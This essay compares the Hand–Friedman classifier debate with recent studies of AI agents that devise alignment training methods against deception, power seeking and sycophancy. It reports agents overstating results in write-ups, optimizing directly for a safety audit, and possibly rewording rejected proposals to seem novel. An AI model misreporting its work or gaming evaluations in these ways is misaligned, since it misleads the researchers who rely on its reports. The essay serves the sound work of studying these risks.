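This is a fair criticism of any paper that claims better behaviour but supports the claim with a weak comparison. However, it replaces the original conclusion with a milder one, that the field has advanced in a different way than its papers claimed. It also assumes that cheaper training does not improve alignment, but it could, depending on how researchers use the savings.

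In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth). Each method could train for only about 30 minutes on one GPU. Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 28% used DPO or a similar preference method, while reinforcement learning was rare. The share was 95% for power seeking, where the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. DPO probably helped because it needs little compute, although the study did not try RLHF with more compute.

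The same study contains evidence that the choice of training objective can affect safety. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with some kinds of method forbidden. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, combining three benchmarks. With only supervised fine-tuning allowed, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap when agents could construct their own data and 6.0% when they had to use public datasets unchanged. The best result rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4% with no restriction on the kind of method. Each figure comes from one search on one small model, but the differences are large, and every search tried at least 150 methods.

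### David Hand's argument about classifiers

Statisticians had a similar dispute twenty years ago about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) argued that the practical gains from newer classifiers were much smaller than their developers suggested.

Part of the argument concerns diminishing returns. Suppose we predict an outcome from several measurements, each of which has a correlation of $\tau$ with the outcome and $\rho$ with every other measurement. If the outcome has a variance of 1, the variance left unexplained by $d$ measurements is

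$$V(d) = 1 - \frac{d\tau^2}{1 + (d-1)\rho}$$

With $\tau = \rho = 0.5$, the first measurement explains 25% of the variance, the second adds 8.3 percentage points and the third adds 4.2. All three are equally informative alone, but the later ones mostly duplicate information from the first. Hand expected the same pattern in classifiers, with simple models capturing most of the structure and elaborate ones refining the rest.

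To test this, Hand compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, with the best published result on each of ten randomly selected datasets. The simple method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best result's improvement over always guessing the most common category. Five of the ten are shown here.

| Dataset | Error when guessing | Error of linear method | Lowest published error | Share of improvement achieved | Linear error ÷ lowest error |
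|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satimage | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Splice | 47.5% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Pima | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart Cleveland | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Hand also argued that small gains in the laboratory can disappear in practice because the cases change. In one example, based on a UK bank's records of personal loans, a decision tree at first predicted defaults better than a simpler linear method, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so by the time the bank knew which early customers had repaid and could use the tree, the tree would have lost its advantage.

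Finally, Hand distrusted the comparisons themselves. Inventors often test their own methods, and they know how to get the best results from them. Researchers also reuse the same standard datasets, so some methods will do well on those datasets by chance.

### Friedman's reply and Hand's rejoinder

Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, agreed with most of Hand's premises but not with the conclusion. In *Comment* (Friedman, 2006), he accepted that later gains are smaller than early ones, that the first evidence for a new method is often suspect, and that important problems remain unsolved. He concluded only that easy gains come first and that researchers should test new methods more carefully.

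Friedman compared the error rates in Hand's table directly, as in the last column above. On six of the ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method. He pointed out that if a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail.

He added that a method can improve without its error rate changing. Suppose a borrower has a 90% chance of repaying, and an old method estimates 55% while a new one estimates 88%. Both predict repayment, so they have the same error rate, but a bank that sets interest rates according to risk would do better with the new one. Friedman regarded support vector machines and methods that combine many classifiers as major advances.

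In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that these were significant advances and softened his original claim to say that people had exaggerated their practical impact. He suggested that he and Friedman were describing the same glass as half empty and half full. Hand worked on credit scoring and fraud detection, where people's behaviour changes, while Friedman had cited science and engineering, where the underlying laws are more stable. Hand also conceded that someone could always build a more elaborate model to handle any particular change, but only after recognizing that it was coming.

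Much of their disagreement is about which measure matters, and that depends on how the method is used. If a safety monitor misses 1.4% of harmful requests instead of 8.3%, and each missed request does equal harm, it prevents five sixths of the remaining harm, so Friedman's ratio is the right measure. If attackers change their methods after the monitor is released, its error rate on old attacks may predict little about its error rate on new ones, and Hand's warning applies. The DeepMind test of harmful-request detectors fits that warning, because the probes built on sparse autoencoders fell behind the linear probe only on unfamiliar prompts.

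Neither side relied on an equivalence proof. Linear discriminant analysis and a neural network are different methods, so Hand's evidence limits how large the gains could be but does not show that the newer methods were old ones under another name. Friedman did acknowledge that such renaming happens. He wrote that people often react strongly to the suggestion that an exciting method is a variation of an existing one "expressed in new vocabulary", and that those who suggest it tend to be unpopular at first.

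### Why authors overstate novelty

The values that machine-learning papers emphasize may help explain this reaction. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis, includes a study by Birhane and collaborators of highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They identified 67 values that the papers presented as merits. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalization and efficiency, and novelty came sixth.

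Novelty is prominent in claims about new methods, but performance matters more. An author who gets a better score with a new loss function can claim both novelty and improved performance, while one who gets the same score by tuning an old loss can claim only the improvement. Authors therefore have an incentive to credit the gain to whatever is new. An equivalence proof refutes the claim that the loss is new, and comparison with a well-tuned baseline may also refute the claim that it performs better.

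This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Birhane's ranking describes influential papers rather than what reviewers reward, and it places building on past work above novelty. The accepted ICLR submissions mentioned above also suggest that reviewers tolerate some overlap with earlier work. A direct test would give reviewers two versions of the same paper, only one of which states that the method reduces to a known one, and compare the scores.

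### AI systems as inventors of methods

AI agents now propose and test training methods themselves, and they too overstate their results, even without career incentives. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether a model can invent a technique that matches a recent human one it has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. In this evaluation, agents submitted the best of many nearly identical runs.

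The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and the agents claimed more in their write-ups than their results supported. The test was demanding because the researchers chose a human method that had already succeeded, and many human teams given the same task and budget might also have failed. It also covered only one technique. But it compared the agents' inventions with a strong known method, a comparison that many papers about new methods lack.

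Agents can make large gains without inventing anything fundamental. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss. The agents had no internet access and started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The best agent, using Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

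None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. According to Prime Intellect, most of the models found similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. The strongest models repeated experiments with borderline results, and after each improvement they removed components that had stopped helping. An auditor would find little novelty in these recipes, but the performance gain is real, because every accepted record had to hold up over eight training runs.

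### Whether automated alignment researchers beat known methods

Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel on each of ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For every failure, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

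They also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' win on all seven failures is weak evidence that they had better ideas, because their best method came from about 150 attempts per failure, while the researchers submitted 30 ideas in total. If all the attempts and human ideas were independent draws from the same distribution of scores, the agents would still win on all seven about 82% of the time. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability tests and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score is biased upwards and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. However, the agents' later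 methods tended to score higher than their earlier ones, so they did more than make many guesses.

The main experiments did not compare the winners with a tuned version of any published method. That comparison matters because the agents relied heavily on known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper.

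On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method share a core mechanism, which is training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. The human proposal cites earlier work that applied this kind of training to the same model to reduce sycophancy. The agents' method, which closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score, adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. To find out how much these pairs contributed, researchers would need to tune the published technique over a similar number of attempts, then remove the pairs from the winning method and retune it.

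The restricted searches on sycophancy come closer to a matched comparison, because supervised fine-tuning is a standard technique and got a similar number of attempts. But Chen and colleagues did not test the winners of those searches on held-out benchmarks.

Another experiment used a strong existing method, Anthropic's full alignment training, as its reference point. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, while the released model, which had received the full training, scored 72%. The agent used only about 2,400 examples, but it optimized directly for that audit, so the comparison probably favours the agent.

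Hand's diminishing returns appear in these results too. On prompt injection, where a model follows malicious instructions hidden in its input, a mid-ranked method lowered the audit's harm score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 2.1. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one. The agents' methods also grew more complex over time, but among methods proposed at the same stage, complexity had little relation to score. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave open whether the pattern of diminishing returns is real.

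### Checking the novelty of AI-produced methods

Chen and colleagues also tried to make the agents more original. In two extra searches, an agent could train a method only if a language model with web access rated it sufficiently surprising given earlier work. On a scale from 1 to 100, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. Greater novelty did not reliably improve safety. In the safety audit, the more novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

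Agents could resubmit rejected proposals as often as they liked, so some of the increase in ratings may come from descriptions that sounded more original. The judge, like the novelty checker described earlier, can also miss disguised equivalences.

Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that when training data is closed, outsiders can't tell whether a model discovered a result or reproduced it from that data, perhaps from another language or formulation. A user may then declare the result new based on the model's report of an unsuccessful search. Mossel therefore wants developers to release searchable training data and full transcripts along with such claims. The same problem arose in InnovationEval, where two newer models did better on the task because they had already been exposed to the human technique.

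It is easier to judge whether a result is new when it solves a famous open problem, because experts know that nobody had published a solution. Training methods have no comparable list of unsolved problems. An equivalence proof can help because it does not require access to the agent's training data. If someone proves that a loss proposed by an agent equals a published one, the loss is not new, however the agent arrived at it. But someone first has to guess which published loss to compare it with, and failing to find a match does not prove that the method is new.

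Mistaking an old method for a new one does limited harm when benchmarks can measure the outcome, because the method still makes the model safer. Much alignment research lacks such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-produced research on tasks that are hard to supervise could look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then wrongly believe they had aligned a system.
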